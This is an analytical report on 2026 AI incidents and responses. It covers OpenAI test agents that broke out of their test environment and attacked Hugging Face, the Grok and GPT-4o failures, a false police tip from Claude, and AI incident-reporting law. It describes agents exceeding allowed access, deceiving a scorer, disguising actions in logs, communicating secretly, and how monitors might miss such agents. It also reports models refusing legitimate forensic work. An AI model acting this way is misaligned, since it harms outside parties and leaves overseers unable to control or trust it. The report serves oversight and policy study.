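The large number of actions made the signals hard to read. Hugging Face's replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, contains 17,613 actions, starting on 9 July with preparations on another company's computers. Most of them failed, and in extracts that skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company explains that thousands of failed attempts hid the few that worked. A human attacker might have found the same weaknesses but would not have tried so many paths in so little time.

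About 71% of the actions had taken place by the end of Saturday, but a stop on Sunday morning might still have prevented harm. Agents obtained credentials for production databases on Sunday afternoon and copied private source code early on Monday. The count of actions was therefore a poor measure of harm. The decline after Saturday was not entirely due to the defenders, since many of the agents' runs ended early on Sunday for reasons that outside investigators could not determine.

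The damage was limited. Agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers and downloaded four private code repositories, but the only customer content they reached was solutions to cybersecurity tests, held in five datasets. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models or software its users download.

Hugging Face also used AI agents to analyse the attackers' log, and says they did in hours what would normally take days. The analysis mattered for revoking credentials. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the attacking agents had disguised their traffic.

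Hugging Face lost time at the start of this work because it had no suitable model ready. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The requests contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with openly available weights, and ran it on its own computers. The company advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it. Companies like Anthropic could also approve known security teams in advance, though anyone who took over an approved account would gain the same access.

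Hugging Face published a fuller record, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The agents had used an application on the cloud service Modal as a base, and on 29 July Hugging Face clarified that they had exploited a customer's unprotected application and had not broken into Modal itself.

### How two investigations became one

After Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether its data was affected. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI's technical report dates it to 17 July. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

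On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found credentials for Hugging Face in files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, and it replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package service.

The overlap was convincing because both companies' records supported it. OpenAI's records showed what its agents had collected, and Hugging Face's showed which credentials the attacker had taken and where some of the traffic came from. Finding the credentials in OpenAI's files would not have proved much alone, since stolen credentials can be passed on. Once the companies compared records, they needed less than a day to settle a question that had been open since the attack.

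If Hugging Face had already found OpenAI's network name by 17 July, a technical conversation between the two companies that day could have linked the break-in to OpenAI's tests sooner. That would have been too late to help Hugging Face, but OpenAI might have stopped the tests before agents attacked its own systems on 19 July.

Other affected companies waited longer for full details. On 28 July, a week after its first announcement, OpenAI disclosed that the models had broken into four accounts on four other services. It did not name the services and said it would notify their owners directly. Forlini confirmed that Modal was one of the companies involved.

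### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring, in which AI systems read the reasoning and actions of other models, to training and testing. When a monitor finds something worrying, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If those notified cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. They also have the authority to end the experiment.

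A test should now stop unless someone finds a good reason to continue it, whereas in June the test continued unless someone found a reason to stop it. OpenAI was also working on a system to end tests automatically if nobody answered the page within a short time. Automatic trading halts on stock exchanges follow a similar principle.

Together, the two limits allow up to an hour between a monitor's alarm and a pause. On 11 July, the agents first extracted credentials from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 and posted stolen credentials to the message board 26 minutes later, at 05:04.

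The table applies the hour to three moments in July, assuming that the alarm comes immediately, staff use all the time they have, and the pause works at once.

| Alarm | Latest pause | Next important step by agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access, 8 July, 00:06 | 01:06 | First theft from Hugging Face, 11 July, 04:38 | Pause comes more than 3 days earlier |
| First theft, 11 July, 04:38 | 05:38 | Credentials shared, 05:04 | Pause comes 34 minutes too late |
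| Actual alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 13:03 | Agents use stolen cloud credentials, 14:43 | Pause comes 1 hour 40 minutes earlier |

Even in the second case, the pause would have been useful. The agents did not run their first command on Hugging Face's servers until 16:07 that day, ten and a half hours after the latest time for a pause. But the shared credentials would have stayed valid until someone told Hugging Face and it revoked them. The rules would work best if they treated unexpected internet access, or secret communication between agents, as a severe alarm, because waiting for evidence of theft would use up most of the available time.

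The number of attackers also grew quickly. One agent found the way in that morning, and by the afternoon nearly all the active agents on the message board had joined. If the number rose from one to about 480 in 11 hours, it doubled every 75 minutes on average. Many agents probably joined at once after reading the same message, so the growth was less regular. At the average rate, the number would slightly less than double during an hour's delay and grow about 21-fold during the five and a half hours that OpenAI took on 19 July.

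The rules leave some important matters open, including what counts as a false alarm. The responders of 27 June could have met the 30-minute limit by deciding that agents in a hacking test were behaving much as expected. OpenAI's planned list of behaviours that require escalation whatever the context matters more than the exact time limit. The list includes attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised cooperation between agents, and it would have covered both the May and June observations.

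The 30-minute rules are also tied to the monitors that read models' reasoning, whereas the alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from conventional security tools. OpenAI intends its new escalation plan to cover security signals too. Until it does, two teams could each see a different part of the same problem, as happened in the spring.

The number of agents that staff pause also matters. Pausing one agent would have left more than a thousand others working on the message board. Pausing a whole test is safer, but false alarms then disrupt more work. If a test has 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly raises a severe alarm about one in every thousand, staff would face 20 false alarms, up to ten hours of checking and perhaps 20 interruptions. Researchers would tolerate this in a rare, high-risk test. If it happened every day, they would be tempted to call doubtful alarms false so they could keep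 working.

### Whether better monitoring would have given a day's warning

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team "more than a day" before the agents broke into Hugging Face. For this to be true, the alarm would have had to come before about 04:38 on 10 July. The agents had been on the internet since the start of 8 July, and on the new message board since that afternoon, so a monitor would have had more than 36 hours to notice one of them.

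The agents also made little effort to hide their thinking. When one found the board, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Agents wrote openly about deceiving the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI has run records of the attack through another system, which reviews risky actions for its customers. In these preliminary tests, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined. The claim that a monitor reading the agents' reasoning would have raised an alarm is therefore believable. Before July, OpenAI's monitoring concentrated on its staff's use of coding agents and did not cover most research of this kind.

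The day's warning is weaker evidence of how the monitors would perform in the next incident. OpenAI improved them after studying this one, and says that hindsight helped it recognise such behaviour. A fair test would use incidents the developers had not seen. It would also count false alarms, because a monitor that flags every run would have given the same warning. The monitors also cannot be expected to do as well with agents that know about them and write down less of their plans.

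A better alarm would also have solved only part of the problem. The May observation came about 46 days before the break-in, and the June alert 14 days before. An alarm on 9 July would have been the fourth warning, and its effect would have depended on the people who received it and on the new rule requiring them to pause. OpenAI's claim is about detection delay, which did cause the longest wait in July. But in May and June the company already had warnings and lost time verifying them and deciding what to do.

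The claim may be too modest in one respect, because monitors might have raised an alarm weeks before the test began if they had covered training, as they are now supposed to. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding computers had increased over time and that agents' secret communication had become more serious.

### What outside investigators could check

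Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is the best independent evidence about the agents. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was accelerating, more than 90% soon joined the attack.

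OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues give a somewhat different account. The agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that prove a task complete within hours of setting up the board. They believed, wrongly, that the scorer would also read their records to check how they had obtained the codes, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Protecting the answers more carefully would not have removed that motive, but withdrawing the impossible tasks probably would have weakened it.

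The investigators also found that in about 7% of the records they evaluated, agents had made some of their actions look like different ones, which is a problem for anyone who relies on logs during a response. All the cases were small. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Both statements can be true if they refer to different logs, but responders would need to know which log to trust before an incident starts. The agents did not seem inclined to alter their recorded reasoning, which makes that reasoning more useful for now.

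Wijk and colleagues mostly examined the events of 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, the earlier events in training and the attack on OpenAI's own systems. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or confirm its claims. Their work therefore does not independently check who knew what in May and June, the response of 19 July or the claim about a day's warning. Those accounts come from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings.

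The investigation had other limits. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long records and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report points out. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their drafting choices, but they stand by their conclusions.

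A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong objected to OpenAI's terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The objection is reasonable, because the most useful facts about a slow response are likely to embarrass the company that was slow. But the invitation had advantages, because OpenAI let the investigators in while its own inquiry was still under way and invited them back twice with more data after they pointed out gaps. A public agency would need the power to start just as early.

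### Disputed press reports and California's lawsuit

OpenAI did not say in its 21 July announcement when it had discovered its agents' role. Reuters then reported that the intrusion had lasted from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI had not connected it with its agents until several days later. According to Forlini's account of the reporting, employees began to see signs of an escape over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. Smith writes in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* that OpenAI told Reuters the news agency's report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

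OpenAI's technical report later gave the same dates for the break-in, 19 July for the alert and 20 July for the connection, so the inaccuracies must have concerned something else. OpenAI disputed the earlier report without correcting it, which left outsiders unsure about the timeline until 5 August, when OpenAI gave the conference talk that Willison summarised. The warnings of May and June became widely known only when the technical report appeared.

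In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The timeline supports part of that argument. Staff had seen agents accessing the internet without permission and had investigated how they moved through the network, and OpenAI restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken control of an internal service. On 26 May agents doing unrelated work used other people's exposed credentials to create files on Hugging Face, although OpenAI may have learned of this only afterwards.

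OpenAI can say in its defence that it repaired the flaw it knew about, and that the agents then found one nobody had known about. This is a good answer to the charge that it ignored a known flaw, but a less convincing reason for restarting, because agents that had just found one unknown flaw were likely to look for another.

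## Withdrawal of faulty AI systems and legal reporting deadlines

When a fault appears in a publicly used AI system, its maker can usually switch the system off or restore an older version, and may also have to report the fault to a government. In 2025, two chatbot makers stopped faulty updates within hours or days. In July 2026, an AI model sent a false murder tip to the police, and its maker took ten weeks to notice.

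| | OpenAI's GPT-4o update | xAI's Grok update | Anthropic's false police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24 April 2025 | 7 July 2025, about 23:00 in California | 18 July 2026, 23:27 in Philadelphia |
| Maker knew | by 27 April | by the next afternoon | 28 September |
| First action | late on 27 April, new instructions to the model | 8 July, chatbot paused | 7 October, police told |
| Time from start | 3 days, or 5 to full withdrawal | 16 hours | 81 days |

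### Why OpenAI's tests passed a flattering model

After an update in April 2025, GPT-4o began to flatter people and agree with almost anything. It was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users reported that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas (VentureBeat, 2025).

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, the company scores them using several "reward signals", and the model learns to write answers that score higher. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked useful alone, but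 together they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

OpenAI then checked the update in four ways. Automated tests covered personality and skills such as mathematics and coding. Safety tests mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users. Experts tried the model by hand, and a small number of ordinary users tried it in a comparison with the old version. None of the release tests measured flattery. Some experts felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the users liked it, and OpenAI decided to launch.

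The user trial had the same weakness as the new training signal, because both measured approval. Users may well press thumbs-up when the model has just praised their bad idea. A larger trial of the same kind would therefore have made OpenAI more confident in the faulty model. Once users posted their conversations publicly, people the model was not flattering could judge its replies.

The public release also exposed rare cases. If the model gives dangerous encouragement in one conversation out of 10,000, a trial of 2,000 conversations would have an 82% chance of missing the problem. With 500 million users each having one conversation in a week, it would occur about 50,000 times.

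OpenAI now says launching the update was the wrong decision, and it was a poor one even given what the company knew then. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, so hardly anyone outside the company was waiting for it, and a week's delay to look into the experts' doubts would have done little harm.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched early use for two days and by Sunday concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

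### Grok's 16 hours

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on X. At about 23:00 California time on 7 July 2025, an update reactivated old instructions that were no longer meant for use. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed the update and said it was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot. Abandoned code had similarly caused Knight Capital's losses.

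The starting time assumes that xAI's account of the cause is correct. Czopek (2025) points out in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the company had also changed Grok's published instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. If that change contributed, the fault began at least a day earlier.

xAI has not divided the 16 hours into detection, checking and decision. A statement from Grok's account, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), credited X's users with helping the company to identify problems quickly. Much of the delay fell overnight in California, when fewer staff were likely to be watching but users elsewhere were awake.

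Pausing Grok stopped new posts but left the old ones online. At the six-hour half-life measured on X, a post from the first hour would have received more than 80% of its reposts by the time of the pause. xAI was still deleting posts about three hours later. Its position was unusually favourable because Musk controlled both the chatbot and the platform, so xAI did not have to persuade another company to remove posts.

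### A murder tip that nobody noticed

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

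ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Claude's instructions from Anthropic's report. They barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. The incident was therefore partly the result of a badly written test, although inventing a witness statement is bad behaviour under any instructions.

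Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, after 72 days, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. They could hardly have discovered the source, because an anonymous tip from a program looks much like one from a person, and only Anthropic had a record that identified the author.

Anthropic had been searching its records for more serious events. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, describes a search of about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model did). A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search confirmed four break-ins that Anthropic already knew about and found nothing else as severe. A search for break-ins could easily miss a short form sent to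 a public website. Anthropic later extended its reviews to other kinds of task with internet access.

The nine-day delay after discovery is harder to excuse. Anthropic was also dealing with other cases at the time. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a model under test had filed 20 visa applications with the State Department, one in May and the rest in August. Anthropic told the department on 8 October and the White House a day later. But the transcript showed which site Claude had used and what it had written, so Anthropic should have been able to establish within hours that this tip was false.

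The delay did little damage in this case. The tip went into the site's spam and never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Officials did not explain why. If it had reached a detective, most of the wasted work would probably have happened in the first weeks, long before Anthropic looked into it.

Instead of withdrawing Haiku 4.5, Anthropic cut off its internal evaluations from the live web, which had made the mistake possible (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes the company's claim that a new detection tool blocked every case described in its report. Anthropic built the tool with those cases in mind, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar ones.

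### What makes withdrawal quick or slow

A working earlier version saves the most time, since engineers can restore it before they understand the fault. OpenAI had such a version but still needed a day to return all users to it. Changing the model's instructions was faster but only reduced the problem. Switching a system off is usually fastest, and xAI could do that because few people relied on Grok's public replies for anything urgent.

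People use ChatGPT for work and for personal advice, and other companies build products on OpenAI's models. Many of those companies choose a dated version of a model so that its behaviour will not change without warning. If the fault is in that version, withdrawing it may break their products, and correcting the standard version does not help them. Some users also become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

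If OpenAI had released the GPT-4o update in stages, starting with 5% of users for three days, about 25 million people would have had it instead of 500 million, still more than enough to produce public complaints. The wait would have helped only if staff had paid attention to those complaints, because three more days of thumbs-up ratings would have looked as good as the ratings from the earlier trial.

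The remaining delay is in finding someone authorized to order a withdrawal. A company can name that person before a release and keep someone with the same authority on duty at all hours. OpenAI later gave this kind of authority to staff who oversee its research tests. The decision is harder for a public product because a needless withdrawal interrupts millions of people. It therefore helps to agree in advance on a milder first step, such as new instructions or a partial pause.

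None of this works for a model that people can download. Each user has a separate copy of the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and the maker cannot change or delete that copy. Roetzer, a commentator quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, said after the GPT-4o episode that nobody could have rolled back an open model. The maker can publish a corrected version and ask websites to stop offering the old one. Cloud companies that run the model for others can switch to the corrected version, which may reach most casual users. But anyone with a private copy can keep using the old version, as many developers have kept using unsafe versions of Log4j.

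This permanence has some value for defenders. Hugging Face analysed its July break-in with a downloaded model after commercial models had refused the work, and no supplier could have withdrawn that model partway through. But it also makes testing before release more important for downloadable models, because a maker that finds a fault afterwards can only warn people.

### The reporting duties in December 2026

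The European Union and California now legally require AI incidents to be reported, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants or control critical infrastructure. A separate reporting duty covers the most powerful general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets out how the makers of these models can comply.

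| Rules | What counts | When the clock starts | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU fundamental-rights law | the provider becomes aware of the incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach | national market surveillance authority | 2 August 2026 on paper, later in practice |
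| EU Code of Practice | similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | the company becomes aware that its model was involved | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure | the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | duty since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | the developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | 1 January 2026 |
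| New York, RAISE Act | critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | the developer determines that an incident occurred, in the governor's description | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 requires providers to report immediately after establishing a link, or a reasonable likelihood of a link, between their system and the harm. The deadlines in the table are outer limits. A provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

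Article 73 may not bind anyone yet. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, and in May 2026 negotiators agreed on new dates of December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponement covers the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets their requirements, but Article 73 is in a different chapter, which keeps its original date. On the most natural reading, the reporting duty exists but applies to no systems until the definition takes effect.

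Summaries of the California law differ on who has to report incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, mentions only large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Another firm, ZwillGen, says all frontier developers must report. The statute supports ZwillGen's reading, since the reporting clause is not limited to large developers. Only large developers face fines, which can reach $1 million per violation. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

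New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the changes brought the act closer to California's law but kept its shorter reporting deadline. Davis Polk confirms that the reporting duty covers all frontier developers. According to IRMI, a report must give the date of the event, describe it briefly, explain why it qualifies and state whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

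When New York's 72-hour reporting period starts matters as much as how long it is. Under the bill that lawmakers passed in June 2025, the clock also started when a developer learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had happened. If the clock starts only when the developer "determines" that an incident happened, the developer can postpone the deadline by continuing to investigate. The department could settle this using its power to write detailed rules.

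Federal policy may still override both state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York's 72-hour rule is in tension with the administration's wish for a single national law. A presidential order cannot cancel a state statute by itself; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

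On 9 October 2026 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was not optional. This was the force's first action, and it was prompted by the visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Curi and colleagues point out that the statement did not define an incident or name a penalty. It referred to a memorandum that the leading companies had signed in September, which Trump had called "morally binding". It is therefore very uncertain whether a court would enforce the demand.

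### Whether the false tip had to be reported

None of the four sets of rules seems to have required Anthropic to report the Philadelphia tip. The table shows the deadline each would have set if the tip had qualified, counting from its discovery on 28 September.

| Rules | Did the tip qualify? | Deadline if it had |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | no | 13 October |
| Code of Practice | very probably not | 13 October |
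| SB 53 | almost certainly not | 13 October |
| RAISE Act | not yet in force, and probably not | 1 October |
| White House demand | yes by its wording, but it came too late | at once |

Article 73 of the AI Act does not apply because the event happened outside the EU and Claude was not acting as a high-risk system. The Act does treat some police uses of AI as high-risk, such as judging the reliability of evidence, but here the police received a message and were not using the model.

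The best argument for reporting under the Code is that a false tip can affect an innocent person's rights by directing suspicion at them. But the Code's category for rights violations covers breaches of EU law, and it is difficult to see which EU law a message to the Philadelphia police could break. Nobody suffered serious harm to health or property either.

Three of the four parts of California's definition require death, injury or catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape control or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but Claude misled the police rather than Anthropic. It is also unclear whether Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model in the first place.

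The answer might be different if the police had acted on the tip and injured somebody during an arrest. California would then have to decide whether Claude's behaviour was a "loss of control", which the statute does not define. Nobody at Anthropic had intended Claude to contact the police, which supports calling it a loss of control. But Claude was doing the kind of task it had been given, and its instructions allowed it to submit forms.

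Anthropic told the police within nine days of discovery, so it would have met a 15-day deadline. The 72 days before discovery would not have counted. Reports under these laws go to regulators or emergency officials, and the company generally does not have to tell the victim, which is what Philadelphia complained about. The White House demand is better on this point because the force told Anthropic to be open with the organisations affected.

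The two chatbot failures also fit the definitions poorly. Serious harm to mental health can count under the EU Code, but OpenAI would first have had to connect a particular person's harm to GPT-4o, which may take months. Grok's posts caused outrage without any obvious death, injury or large loss of property. A prosecutor might argue that they broke EU rules protecting fundamental rights, but that is a legal question that a company could not settle in a few days.

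### What a deadline in days can achieve

xAI stopped Grok before even a 24-hour deadline would have expired. OpenAI finished withdrawing its update about two days after recognising the problem, inside New York's 72 hours. A report to a government could not have shortened either response, and officials have no way to restore an earlier version of a company's model.

Reporting deadlines can be more useful when a serious incident has earlier, milder stages. OpenAI's staff investigated its agents' activity on 27 June 2026, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A 72-hour deadline counted from that day would have fallen on 30 June, and whoever wrote the report would have had to ask what the agents were doing and why the test was still running. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the break-in. Laws that focus on death and catastrophe do not cover most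 of the warnings that come first. The law probably did not require a report in June, because nobody had been hurt and the fourth part of California's definition excludes behaviour that a test is designed to bring out.

A report can also warn others. Anthropic saw Claude submit forms wrongly during two evaluations, OSWorld and Odysseys, and during internal use. OSWorld is public, so other companies that run it could check their own records for the same behaviour. California's law does little to prompt such checks. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary says that officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, and the bill's digest, in a copy published by Sidley, says that certain reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Secrecy may encourage companies to be frank, but another developer could repeat a mistake that the state already knows about.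 Under European rules on software flaws, reports do go to the other countries concerned.

Accountability is the strongest argument for a deadline. A dated report records what a company knew and when, and a prosecutor can later compare it with internal records, which makes it riskier to keep quiet. However, a deadline that runs from discovery also gives a company a small reason not to look hard for problems. Of the 81 days that Philadelphia waited, 89% came before discovery. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes California's nearest remedy, a requirement that large developers assess catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, by default every three months. Such an assessment might reveal a pattern of unauthorised actions, but it need not mention a single false form.

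### Late, incomplete and unnecessary reports

Little public evidence yet shows whether AI companies obey these laws. California is due to publish its first anonymised summary of incident reports in 2027, and New York has no incident reports to count. The companies disclose some events that the laws seem not to cover, including the Philadelphia tip and six reports of unexpected behaviour that OpenAI published in September, but they choose the timing and wording. Anthropic wrote in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its cases had "minimal real-world impact", and it withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request.

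US rules introduced in 2021 required companies to report serious crashes involving self-driving cars within a day and send an update after ten days. In October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to the company Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about six metres. Cruise filed both reports on time but left out the dragging. It paid a $1.5 million penalty in 2024 and later a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. Although the deadline did not produce an honest account, the authorities could punish Cruise because it had to file a report and filed a false one. In 2025 the regulator extended the one-day limit to five days.

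Short deadlines also produce unnecessary reports. The EU's data protection law gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. Four months after it took effect in 2018, James Dipple-Johnstone, then a deputy commissioner at the UK's data regulator, said its telephone line was receiving about 500 calls a week. In roughly a third of them, the callers decided after a discussion that they did not need to report. He said some organisations reported everything to manage what they saw as their own risk.

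AI companies could generate far more of these defensive reports, because software can search their records for anything suspicious. Anthropic's first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and the search ultimately identified four serious incidents. A company that took the White House's wording literally and reported each possible incident immediately would overwhelm the officials who read the reports, while one that waited for certainty would report late. A brief first notice followed by a fuller report, as Article 73 allows, is a sensible compromise, provided the regulator does not punish companies for early mistakes they correct.

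## Emergency protocols for attacks, disasters and AI failures

Since 2019, social media companies have had a joint emergency procedure for one narrow kind of incident, when an attacker films a killing and the video spreads from site to site. On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast 17 minutes of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook said nobody reported the video until 29 minutes after the broadcast began, and that it took the video down after New Zealand police called. By then the video had about 4,000 views. Within 24 hours Facebook had removed 1.5 million copies, about 300,000 of which had got past its upload filter.

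### One check for many platforms

The companies built the procedure through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that keeps a shared database of hashes. A hash is a number that a program computes from a file and can use to identify it. For pictures, platforms need a hash that changes only slightly when someone alters the picture slightly. PDQ, a method for still images that Facebook published in 2019, turns each picture into a hash of 256 ones and zeros. The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 positions, and Facebook suggests treating two pictures as the same if their hashes differ in 31 or fewer.

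Once a moderator at one company has confirmed what the video shows, computers at all the other companies can recognise close copies without anyone watching it again. But if a user crops the picture, adds a wide border or films it from another screen, more than 31 positions in the hash may change. The altered copy then gets through until somebody finds it and adds its hash. A looser limit would catch more of these copies, but it would also block more innocent pictures.

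GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* sets four conditions for an emergency: a real attack has occurred, an attacker or accomplice filmed it, the film shows murder or attempted murder, and the film is spreading on members' platforms or seems certain to. A moderator can check most of this by watching the video, without knowing who the attacker is or why he did it. GIFCT's operating board then declares the emergency, and members share their hashes of the video.

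On 14 May 2022, a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and livestreamed the attack on Twitch, which Amazon owns.

| | Christchurch, 2019 | Buffalo, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| End of the live broadcast | stopped by itself after 17 minutes | Twitch cut it off within two minutes of the first violence |
| Views of the original | about 4,000 | about 20 people watching live, according to press reports |
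| Distinct video versions that companies shared | more than 800 | about 130 in 26 hours |
| Copies removed | 1.5 million by Facebook in 24 hours | no comparable count |
| Views of copies | no reliable total | more than 3 million for one copy, according to press reports |

Twitch responded about as fast as anyone could hope for, but the video still spread because one viewer's recording was enough to start the copying. Counter Extremism Project's *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online* quotes its adviser Hany Farid, a computer scientist, who said that millions of people had already watched and shared the footage. Paul Ash, a New Zealand official who worked on the government's response to Christchurch, told RNZ (2022) that the video had not gone viral as the Christchurch video had, partly because of the shared hashes. The smaller number of versions gives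 Ash some support. But GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022) cautions that this number does not show how many people saw the video, and a single version can collect millions of views.

Most of the known failures involved links to copies of the video on outside sites. The hash of a video cannot match a web address. Tech Policy Press' *Internet trolls should not dictate the terms of public exposure to hate* found that Facebook users shared one such link more than 12,000 times before the company removed it. Facebook could block links it knew about, but Fortune (2022) points out that every new upload to an outside site created another link to find. GIFCT had announced the year before that it would add links and attackers' manifestos to the database, but it had not finished when the attack happened.

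The joint response was also much slower than Twitch's. doc.surf's *2022 Buffalo shooting* puts the first call to the police at 14:31, and GIFCT activated the protocol at 16:52, two hours and 21 minutes later. Its staff and members were already in contact, but members could share hashes of the footage only after the activation. GIFCT does not say how much of the interval was spent checking the conditions and how much was spent on the decision. It could have used a reversible hold, letting Twitch share a provisional hash at once and withdrawing it if the event did not qualify.

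By June 2022 GIFCT had opened communications over more than 270 attacks but activated the full protocol for only three, so false alarms were not the problem. It has since retired the protocol. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* describes its replacement, the Perpetrator Content Incident, which uses the same database.

### AI-made falsehoods after attacks

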